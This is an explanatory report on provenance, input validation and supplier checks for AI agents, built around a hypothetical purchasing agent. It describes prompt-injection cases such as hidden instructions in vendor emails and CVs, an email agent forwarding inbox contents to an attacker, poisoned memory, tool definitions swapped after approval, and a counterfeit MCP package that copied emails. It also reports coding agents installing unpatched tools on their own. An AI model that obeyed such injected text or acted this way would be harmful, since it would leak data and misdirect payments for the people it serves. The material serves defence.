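# Data provenance and input validation for AI agents

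## What an AI agent reads and who wrote it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. A person gives it a goal, such as finding a cheaper source of a machine part, and the model decides which searches to run, which files to open and which messages to send. Researchers and standards bodies have not agreed on an exact definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines agents as programs that take in information and act on their own towards a goal set by someone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that such a system uses external tools and works on behalf of a user. Assistants that run code, agents that browse the open web and agents that write software all fit both descriptions.

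Much of what an agent reads comes from people its operator does not know, and the agent may act on it before anyone else has looked at it. The operator is the organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. A supplier is any outside party that provides the operator with data, a tool, a model or a finished agent. Provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, who changed it and how it arrived. Without this record, an operator has little basis for deciding how much the data should influence a purchase, a payment or a message to a customer.

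The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agents more finely, among model developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties whose services agents visit, and users. The deployer in that scheme is the operator, and the developers and tool providers are suppliers. Website owners are harder to classify because they provide data but usually have no contract with the operator and may not know that the agent exists.

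### The parts of an agent

The language model does the reasoning and planning. The operator writes its instructions, which set out the agent's role and limits, usually in a "system prompt" that comes before all other text. Tools are functions or services the model can call, such as search, email or a payment system. A retrieval store is a collection of documents from which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model during a task. Memory is information the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones.

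IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, groups past interactions and outside knowledge sources together as memory. Separating the two makes authorship easier to trace, because people usually fill a retrieval store, whereas the agent writes its own memory. The framework also covers protocols, which are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. A common one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to outside tools and data sources. Operators place controls on these components, such as access limits and human approvals, and keep logs.

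Most agents run in a cycle called ReAct, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes step by step. The model receives its instructions, a list of its tools and a task. It reasons about the current state, calls a tool with particular arguments and receives the result. Each result is added to the text the model uses to plan its next step, so after a dozen tool calls most of that text may come from outside the organisation.

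### How outside data gets in

The user's message is the most visible channel. Even here the user may not be the author, since people paste in emails, reports and code that others wrote.

Agents also open web pages, emails and files on their own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists web pages, software repositories, support tickets, emails and PDFs as places where an attacker can leave instructions for the agent that the user never sees. IMDA rates an agent that can search the web as more vulnerable than one that can read only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff.

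An AI agent's model reads both the results its tools return and the tools' descriptions, which it needs to decide which tool to call. Results go straight into the model's working text, so a compromised tool can feed it malicious content as well as run malicious code, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from five countries note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers can publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a server can also silently replace a harmless tool's definition with a malicious one after the tool has been approved, and many client programs never check the definition again.

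Retrieved passages and memories look like internal data, but their content often comes from outside. A contract in the retrieval store may contain clauses written by the other party's lawyers. A saved note may repeat a false claim from a web page, and the agent can keep acting on it long after the page is gone. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes memory as the component that can turn a temporary attack into persistent control.

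When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. The receiving agent usually gets the message without its sources. An error or a planted claim can then reach agents that never read the page where it started.

Before an operator deploys a model, developers train it on vast amounts of text and often train it further on material for a particular task. The operator who buys access to the model typically sees none of this training data, and cannot trace a behaviour back to the person who wrote the passage that caused it.

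### One sequence of tokens

At run time, software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into one sequence for the model to continue. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes this process for conversations. A program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and some content. A template turns that list into one sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each message begins or ends. These markers are conventions that each model learns in training, and two chat models in the documentation use different ones even though both started from the same base model.

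Tool results join the same run of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers intend the markers to rank this text, so that the system prompt outranks the user's message and tool output informs the model without commanding it. Nothing in the model's architecture enforces that ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass in a value so that the database engine can never run it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, which is partly why they sometimes follow instructions in text they should treat only as information.

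### Why acting is riskier than summarising

A bad summary can mislead its reader, but the reader still has a chance to notice the error. An agent with tools may act before anyone notices. Ye and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but potentially catastrophic from a stranger. The two requests can be worded identically, so the agent needs to know who made the request to respond safely.

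According to IMDA, an agent's error can do more harm when it executes financial transactions than when it summarises internal meetings. An agent can also damage a database if it has write access rather than read-only access. Errors are more serious when they are hard to reverse: an agent can reschedule a meeting, but it cannot easily undo a contract or recall an email to an outside party. Mistakes can also compound, as when an invented inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much stock.

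The same malicious text has very different effects in different systems. David C describes a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text telling the model to approve the application, and the damage is a wrong score. David C argues that once a model can call tools, the impact becomes the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email agent that reads a stranger's message, follows instructions hidden in it, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. That attack requires an agent that can read untrusted mail, access private data and send messages.

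### A purchasing agent

A purchasing agent uses most of these channels. Suppose a manufacturer deploys one to handle routine orders. The agent reads quotations and invoices emailed by vendors, the firms that sell the manufacturer parts and services. Vendors count as suppliers in the wider sense, because the agent acts on the data in their invoices. The manufacturer also buys a company-risk data feed, which covers the finances and legal standing of other firms. The agent searches the web for prices and alternatives, and keeps notes on past dealings. It can make payments below a set limit, and proposes larger ones for a person to approve.

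The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker gains the agent's privileges by compromising a low-risk tool in its workflow, then modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under the agent's trusted identity.

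The manufacturer can start by listing what its agent reads:

| Input | Who wrote it | Route to the model | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff request | An employee, or someone using the employee's account | Chat message | A purchase beyond the employee's authority |
| Vendor email | The vendor, or someone posing as the vendor | Company mailbox | A hidden instruction redirects a payment or leaks prices |
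| Invoice | The vendor's staff or billing software, or a forger | Email attachment | Payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong account |
| Company-risk feed | The data firm, drawing on registries and news reports | Tool result | Approval of a fraudulent vendor, or rejection of a sound one |
| Web page | Anyone | Search tool | False prices or reviews steer the choice of vendor |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Tool connection, often through MCP | The agent picks the wrong tool or sends it confidential data |
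| Payment system reply | The bank or software supplier | Tool result | A duplicate payment, or a failed one that the agent records as complete |
| Contracts and purchasing policy | The manufacturer's staff and vendors' lawyers | Retrieval store | Payment on outdated or altered terms |
| The agent's notes | The agent, from any of the inputs above | Memory | A false bank detail carries over into later orders |
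| Message from a vendor's sales agent | Another organisation's model, from sources it may not disclose | Message between agents | Acceptance of terms that no person offered |
| Training data | Mostly unknown authors, selected by the model's developer | The model itself, before deployment | Persistent bias, or misbehaviour that a particular input sets off |

Several rows list more than one possible author, and the route does not show which one wrote the content. For example, a genuine invoice and a forged one arrive in the mailbox in the same way. The agent's notes are even harder to trace, because a record showing only that the agent wrote them omits the email or web page the information came from.

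### Three ways to manipulate an agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content the agent reads. It takes effect while the agent is working on a task, and it works because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data in its input.

Data poisoning means planting material in stored data (training sets, retrieval stores or memory) to make a system misbehave in a later task. It works because the system relies on what it has already learned or saved.

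An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. It reaches the model during a task and exploits errors in how the model recognises images or text, so it does not need to contain instructions.

For the purchasing agent, an injection might be a line in a vendor's email that tells the model to use a new bank account. Poisoning might be a false company profile that someone placed in the retrieval store weeks earlier. An adversarial example might be a scanned invoice with small changes that cause the model to misread the total. The categories can overlap. If an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's notes, that is poisoning, and it becomes prompt injection when the model later follows the instruction. NIST limits the term "data poisoning" to training data, while more recent work on agents extends it to memory.

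Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP (2026) says the list is based on thousands of real AI security incidents of all kinds. Practitioners probably ranked prompt injection first more because of the damage they expect from it than because of the number of past cases.

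### Validation, sanitisation and screening

Operators have three basic ways to check an input before an agent acts on it. Validation checks that the input has the expected form, range and source, and rejects it otherwise. For an invoice, it could confirm that the total is a number, that it matches the order and that the bank account is the one on file. Sanitisation removes or neutralises parts of an input before the model reads it, for example by stripping invisible text from a web page. Screening uses a classifier or another model to judge whether an input is malicious.

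The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend validating and sanitising all agent inputs, and list prompt injection filters as a separate measure. They expect input controls to only partly mitigate many common risks. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time but covers only what its author foresaw, while a classifier can catch unfamiliar wording but will sometimes be wrong. An invoice can pass checks on its total and account number and still contain an instruction in its free-text description. A plausible order confirmation that an intruder sends from a vendor's real mailbox may get through validation, sanitisation and injection filters, because its format is correct, it has no hidden content and it reads like ordinary business mail.

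## Provenance: establishing where data comes from

Checks on an input's form and wording cannot catch a well-written message from the wrong person, so an operator also needs to know where the input came from. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines provenance broadly as a record of everyone and everything that helped to make a piece of data, influenced it or passed it on. For an emailed invoice, a full record would list the clerk who drafted it, the billing software that turned it into a PDF and the mail servers that carried it.

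### Authentic, unaltered, true and entitled

An operator who knows where data came from may still not know whether an agent should act on it. The operator also has to ask whether the data is authentic (it comes from the person or organisation named as its source), whether it is unaltered since it left that source, whether it is true, and whether its author is entitled to direct the agent. Each question needs its own check, because a yes to one does not settle the next.

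The purchasing agent from the previous section can run into each case. Someone with access to the company mailbox can alter an authentic invoice by changing the account number before the agent reads it. An update from the company-risk feed can arrive unaltered and with a valid signature, but still be false because the data firm copied accounts that a fraudulent company had filed. A vendor can truthfully email the agent that steel prices will rise on Friday and then tell it to order today. Although the vendor is free to give the agent information, only the manufacturer's staff can tell it to buy.

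The answers also depend on which piece of data the operator is asking about. An agent's software can confirm that a page came from a well-known trade magazine's server, but the passage the agent reads may be a comment that a stranger left under the article. The magazine's reputation is not a reason to trust that comment.

Cryptography can establish much about whether data is authentic and whether it has been altered, but an operator needs other evidence to judge whether the data is true. Entitlement is a policy question that the operator has to decide for itself.

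### The W3C model

PROV-DM gives software a common way to record provenance. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a web page or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

In W3C's provenance model, the data firm's scoring run for a rating in the company-risk feed is an activity. It uses two entities, a registry extract and a news article, and generates a third, the rating. The firm is the agent responsible, and if an employee did the work, the provenance record can also show that the employee acted on the firm's behalf. W3C calls the link from the rating back to the registry extract a derivation.

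Derivation is harder to establish than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, yet few people would say that the picture derives from it. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but does not prove it, and the standard does not specify how to establish that what was used influenced the result. The same difficulty arises when a language model reads ten documents and writes one paragraph, which may not derive from all ten.

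A record in this format is a set of claims, and anyone can write a false one. The standard lets people attach provenance to the record itself, including who wrote it, but readers need other tools to verify that information.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a very different hash. An operator who has a trustworthy copy of the original hash can compute the hash of the received file and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the same. The check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, and it doesn't show who made the file.

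A digital signature adds the maker's identity. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. A certificate authority issues a certificate identifying the organisation the key belongs to.

A valid signature shows only that a particular key signed a particular file. The signer may not have written the content, checked it or told the truth, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

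*Content Credentials*, a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), applies signatures to photographs, video and other media. Statements called assertions can describe a file's creation, the device that captured it and later edits. Software wraps these assertions in a claim and signs it with the signer's credential. Other assertions bind the claim to the file, so a reader's software can check who signed the claim and whether the file still matches it.

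A valid credential can accompany a false picture. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to a camera news site, got an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane signed and validated as a Nikon photograph, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused its image authenticity service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Some checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation helps only if the software that checks a signature also checks for revoked certificates.

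### Documentation for datasets and models

Signatures work well for single files, but a buyer of a large dataset also needs a description of what is in it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two established templates. Datasheets cover a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Data statements give details such as the language variety, the speakers and the people who labelled the data. The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, publishes provenance standards that group a dataset's metadata under source, provenance and use. In all three, the dataset's maker chooses what to declare.

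A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software companies use one to find out, for example, which of their programs contain a faulty library. Two widely used formats now extend to AI. SPDX is adding profiles for datasets, models and the relationships between them, and CycloneDX's ML-BOM treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence obligations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that such frameworks specify what to record but assume that the information exists and is reliable. A bill of materials can help an operator find every model trained on a dataset that later turns out to be bad, but only if each developer listed the dataset.

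### The 2025 joint guidance

Official guidance on AI data supply chains is recent. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, reported that no legal, policy or standards framework specifically covered the security of these supply chains. The fullest government guidance is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

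The agencies ask organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path that data takes through an AI system. Organisations should keep the log in a signed, append-only database so that no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed. Anyone who publishes or revises a dataset should sign their version. Organisations that download data should check its hash, discard any data that fails, and sign the dataset when they ingest it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they should stop the run and audit the database.

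Few operators train their own models, so the advice on buying one matters more to them. The agencies say that developers should give assurances about their data and sources, and certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. They also say that buyers should strongly consider demanding this certification formally.

Such a certificate covers only the problems the provider has found. The agencies call filtering web-scale training data a best-effort task and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods. They also warn that content credentials alone cannot establish whether content is true. Most of the detailed advice concerns training datasets, so an operator has to adapt it to the emails, web pages and tool results that an agent reads while it works.

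### What audits of training data found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal experts, tested how much of this information existed in 2023. Mahari and colleagues chose 44 widely used collections of text for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. These contained 1,858 datasets. Annotators traced each one through Hugging Face, GitHub and its original paper to find the licence its creators had given it.

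More than 70% of licences on the hosting sites were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% fell into a different category of permitted use from the licence chosen by the dataset creators, and the site's version was often more permissive. Tracing the datasets by hand cut the unspecified share to 30%, because much of the missing information existed but had been lost as people repackaged the data.

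Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024 and added a comparison of each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources. By volume, 21% of the text carried a licence limiting it to non-commercial or academic use, but 99.8% had a source with some non-commercial restriction. The text often came from models, such as OpenAI's, whose terms forbid using the output to build competitors.

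The licence is one part of a provenance record that researchers can compare at every step. If it disappears or changes along the way, an operator has little reason to trust the rest of the record, such as the author or collection method.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences further downstream by linking datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. This produced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Where the dataset had no licence, the model trained on it had a definite one in 88.8% of cases, so the gap was usually no longer visible at the next step. One popular model for comparing sentences carries a permissive licence and appears in 1,656 applications, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

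These chains cover only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, so the audit can't tell us whether the other 93% are better or worse. In a separate audit of permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues looked for copyright notices, which name the rights holder. When a dataset included its full licence text and a notice, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Applications kept a model's notice in about 6% of cases.

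Content can also pass from one dataset to another without any record. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reconstructs how fine-tuning datasets descend from each other. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contains about 38% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math. Its makers never added the benchmark themselves; the problems came in with other datasets. A careful description of Caco-1.3M's direct sources would not have revealed this.

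An operator using a commercial model depends on what its developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reported that the average score of major developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the areas where they disclosed least. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall.

Developers have since published more, because the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for grading these summaries. When they searched in January 2026, they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which uses the same method, listed 80 summaries, including summaries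 from all six companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none.

The newer summaries contain little that an operator could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the small French developer Pleias received an A+ for both on two of its models. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but omitted which version. None listed the websites its own crawlers had visited, although the official template calls for them. An operator can learn from such a summary what kinds of data went into a model, but not whether a particular page did.

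The first disclosures under a similar Californian law were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies one cause as a "specification gap", in which lawmakers set goals for transparency but require disclosures too weak to meet them. More detail is possible, at least for open models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites OLMo, whose developers document what its training data contains and how they filtered it.

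### Records of what an agent reads

Operators have much more control over the record of what happens after deployment, because they choose the software the agent runs on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on this run-time provenance in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. In their account, a useful record of a tool call includes the tool the agent selected, the arguments it passed, the result, and the later steps that used the result. The record should also show where the arguments came from, because a legitimate payment tool becomes dangerous if the account number comes from a stranger's email.

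Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* defines a format for provenance records. Each record has an identifier, a timestamp and the agent's identity. It also lists the data's source, such as a tool, a database or another agent, along with the data's confidentiality level and hash. Other fields describe any processing, the decision the data fed into, the policy rule that allowed the step and how long to keep the record. The hash can show that nobody has changed the stored data since the software recorded it, but not what happened to the data before then.

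Records form a chain when each one carries the identifier of the record it follows from. In Microsoft's example, a user's question leads to a database lookup, then to a summary that one agent sends another, and finally to the reply. An investigator could trace the reply back to the question. Logging individual records already works, but Microsoft lists this linking as planned.

The chain is reliable as long as each step copies or transforms one known input, but not when a model merges several. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a risk rating, two web reviews and a vendor's email, and then writes "this vendor is reliable". The log records that it read all four before writing the sentence, but not which of them influenced it. Every record in Microsoft's example has a single parent. If the software names only one parent here, it hides the other three sources. Naming all four is safer, but after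 many steps nearly everything the agent writes will appear to depend on nearly everything it has read.

Wang and colleagues classify a model's own account of which sources it used as a declared link, the weakest kind of evidence, because the model can name a source that didn't affect its decision or omit a saved note that did. Logged links are stronger because the surrounding software records them as events happen, but they cover only what the agent read and produced. Finding out what influenced a decision requires rerunning the step without one of the inputs to see whether the result changes, or tracking the flow of information as the agent works.

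For that reason, Wang and colleagues advise operators who need auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable, rather than on more detailed logs. But even a replay shows only which sources influenced the agent, not whether they support its conclusion, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

The break becomes permanent if the agent saves its summary to memory without the sources' identifiers. Someone could also edit the records. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed did not report signing or other protection against later changes. An outside auditor has to trust whoever holds such a log. The agencies' signed, append-only database would address this problem.

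### A record for one item in the risk feed

Suppose a new vendor, Norvik Bearings, emails a quotation, and the purchasing agent looks up the vendor in the company-risk feed. The manufacturer's record of that lookup might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Record and time | R-0412, 3 December 2026, 09:14 | None |
| Task | Staff request R-0410: find a second source of bearings | None |
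| Tool and argument | Company-risk lookup, using Norvik's registration number | The agent copied the number from Norvik's own email (R-0411), and nobody has checked that it belongs to the sender |
| Result | "Low risk. No insolvency proceedings." | None; the log holds the full reply |
| Publisher | The data firm, with a valid signature | The signature covers the firm's reply and none of its sources |
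| Hash | Matches the stored reply | The hash dates from the reply's arrival and covers nothing earlier |
| Original sources | "Registries and news reports" | The firm does not identify any registry entry, article or author |
| Age of the facts | Rating dated 1 December 2026 | The dates of the underlying filings are unknown |
| Processing before delivery | The data firm's scoring method | The method is unknown, including whether a language model summarised the news |
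| Later use | The agent's note R-0415: "Norvik is a safe vendor" | The note also draws on two web reviews, and the log does not show how much each source contributed |
| Authority | Information only; staff approve new vendors | None |

The rating is authentic, and nobody has altered it since it arrived. That doesn't prove that Norvik is solvent, or even that the rating is about the firm that sent the quotation. A fraudster who quotes a sound company's registration number would receive that company's good rating, with a valid signature. The manufacturer can check for this itself by looking up the number in the public register and contacting the company through the details listed there. It has to ask the data firm for the sources, dates and method behind the rating.

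## Assessing suppliers of data, tools and agents

The data firm may decline to name its sources or describe them wrongly, so the manufacturer has to assess the firm as well as its ratings. In a supplier assessment, often called due diligence, an operator investigates an outside party before relying on it and decides how far its own agents may use what that party provides.

### What an assessment can establish

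An assessment can establish who a supplier is, for example whether a product comes from a registered company or from someone known only by an account name. It can also describe the supplier's practices, such as how staff review code or correct wrong records, although most of this information comes from the supplier itself. A contract creates duties that the operator can enforce later. The operator can also inspect and test the product.

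Trust in a supplier is a good reason to consider its products, but the operator still needs evidence about each product and each new version, because a reputable company can deliver a bad item. In autumn 2026 an attacker published a malicious extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, as Arghire reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), the compromised extension was the official one. It added a remote-login key to users' computers and sent out details about them, until version 2.1.314 replaced it. An operator that had assessed both companies thoroughly could still have installed it.

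Suppliers also pass on other people's work. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent through MCP, usually depends on software packages written by others, just as the data firm depends on registries and news sites. The operator has no contract with these people and may not know who they are. Many operators try to keep a tool stable by pinning it, or fixing the exact version they install. But Zorz reported in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) that pinned MCP servers silently fetched new dependencies when the security company Corelight tested them. A bill of materials can list those dependencies, but the operator should also ask whether the supplier pins them.

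### The European standard

ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), treats products and suppliers separately. An operator that uses an external component shall assess the AI security risks and carry out due diligence (provision 5.1.2-4). An operator that uses an external provider shall assess the provider and should ensure that it follows the standard (provision 5.1.2-7). If an outside party is responsible for a security risk in the operator's systems, the operator should obtain assurance that this party can deal with it (provision 5.1.3-3).

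ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An operator therefore has to investigate a provider, but it can still meet the standard if it chooses a provider that does not meet it. These three provisions do not list the questions to ask or the evidence to collect, but an operator can build a procedure from the standard's other provisions and from the Singaporean and Australian-led guidance on agents.

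### Inventory and questions

The assessment starts with a list of what the agents use. ETSI requires operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For an agent, each entry would name a tool, data source, model, add-on or outside agent, and its supplier, version, permissions and responsible employee.

Purchase records will miss many of these entries because developers can install free tools. The security company Koi has observed that MCP servers do not appear in asset inventories or go through vendor risk assessments. Agents install tools too. Zorz reported in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is patching the serious flaws in them. So the operator also has to search employees' computers and the agents'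 configuration files.

An inventory helps the operator decide how thoroughly to assess each supplier. A tool that looks up public exchange rates may need only a quick check, whereas a tool that sends payments needs the full procedure.

The operator can then ask each supplier:

- Which legal entity provides the product, and does its official website list it?
- Where does the data come from, and who can change it on the way?
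- Does a language model write or summarise any of it?
- Which other suppliers does the product depend on?
- How does the supplier review changes, and how does it announce them?
- What security incidents has the supplier had, and how quickly did it tell customers?

Questions about specific facts are more useful than questions about policy. Almost any data firm will say that it validates its data, but an operator that asks which registry a record came from, and on what date, can check the answer.

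IMDA warns that an operator may be unable to see what information a finished agent from an outside supplier relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how it stores and uses data. IMDA calls this "third-party opacity" and advises operators to require disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling.

### Evidence and tests

A supplier should be able to back up its answers with documents. ETSI recommends that developers tell operators about the sources of their training data and the model's intended scope, limitations, guardrails and likely failures. It requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, and to record where training data from public sources came from and how they obtained it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that developers can check whether their data includes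 a page later reported as poisoned. An operator can ask a supplier of live data for the same details.

The supplier of a finished agent can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, without changing the model. ETSI recommends that developers log such changes, and an operator can ask to see the log. IMDA suggests also requesting technical features, such as access keys that work only for certain functions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and data access. These features let the operator observe the product for itself.

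The operator should then run its own tests. ETSI requires operators to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use and to test the whole system before deployment. It also recommends using independent security testers. Staff can run a tool on an isolated machine with dummy accounts and compare what it does with what it is supposed to do. For a data source, they can compare a sample of records with the originals.

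Some useful products will have poor documentation. ETSI allows an operator to use one if it assesses the risk, adds controls to reduce it and justifies the decision in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. The operator also has to share this written justification with the people who use the system. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk.

### Contract terms

IMDA advises operators to settle in the contract who is responsible for what, particularly for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the operator should reconsider whether the deployment still fits its tolerance for risk. For an agent's data and tools, the most useful terms are these:

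| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | How it helps the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Give the source, date and processing of each item, and send corrections | Staff can check an item against the original |
| Notice of changes | Announce new versions, tool descriptions, methods and subcontractors in advance, and keep the old version running for a set period | Staff have time to test the change |
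| Incident reporting | Report breaches and false data within a set number of hours, with a list of affected items | Staff can find the decisions that relied on those items |
| Audit | Let the operator or an independent auditor inspect records and controls | Someone other than the supplier checks its answers |
| The supplier's own suppliers | Name them and place the same duties on them | The duties reach parties with whom the operator has no contract |

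ETSI's standard supports parts of this list. It requires developers to notify operators of security updates, and recommends that they help operators evaluate changes to a model, for instance by offering a preview and keeping numbered versions of the interface. It also recommends that developers and operators support users during and after a security incident, under a process set out in the users' contracts.

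A contract can help the operator learn of a bad update sooner and make the supplier pay for some of the damage, but it cannot stop the update. Many suppliers will not sign such a contract. The developer of a free tool usually owes its users nothing, and a small manufacturer has little chance of negotiating audit rights with a large model developer. When a supplier does not offer the security features an operator needs, IMDA suggests using an alternative, building the product in-house or narrowing the agent's task, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

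### Permissions and re-assessment

An assessment should end with a decision about what the product may do. ETSI requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems to function, and to assess the risk of each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and restricting agents to an allow list of approved tools and versions. Staff should regularly verify that the listed versions are still secure. Each approval must be for a specific version, because otherwise it would also cover the supplier's later releases. The agencies also recommend writing all tool descriptions in one consistent format without persuasive language, so that suppliers can't use advertising to influence which tools an agent selects.

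IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents that come with its vendors' software to each vendor's own platform. A vendor will have tested its agent there, but may not have tested everything the agent could do across MSD's other systems, and the standards for connecting platforms are still immature. With this restriction, MSD does not have to predict every interaction between its vendors' agents. However, an agent may still read hostile messages on its own platform and misuse data that MSD keeps there. MSD also forgoes agent work that spans several platforms, unless it approves an exception.

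Any approval needs an expiry date, and operators should reassess sooner if there is a new version, a changed tool description, a new owner, a security incident or a request for more permissions. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. Operators can apply the same rule to tools and data feeds, where even a small update can do serious harm.

### A counterfeit email tool

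In September 2025, Koi discovered that a tool called postmark-mcp was stealing email. The tool let an agent send messages through Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark maintained a genuine version on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A developer copied it and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

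The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that it affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but described this as a guess. Koi assumed that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi also sells software that detects such packages, which is another reason to treat its estimate with caution.

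Koi said users came to trust the tool while its releases were clean. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so that period lasted about two days. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have blocked the malicious version.

Checking with Postmark would have helped, because the company had never published its MCP server on npm. It tells customers to avoid any package that uses its name but is not listed in its official documentation. Looking up the developer would probably not have helped, because the account had a real name and a history of legitimate projects.

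Staff could also have caught the theft by sending an email from a dummy account, inspecting every recipient, including hidden ones, and repeating the test after the update. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the added line out. A public list of malicious packages would have helped later, because the entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

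### A description that changed after approval

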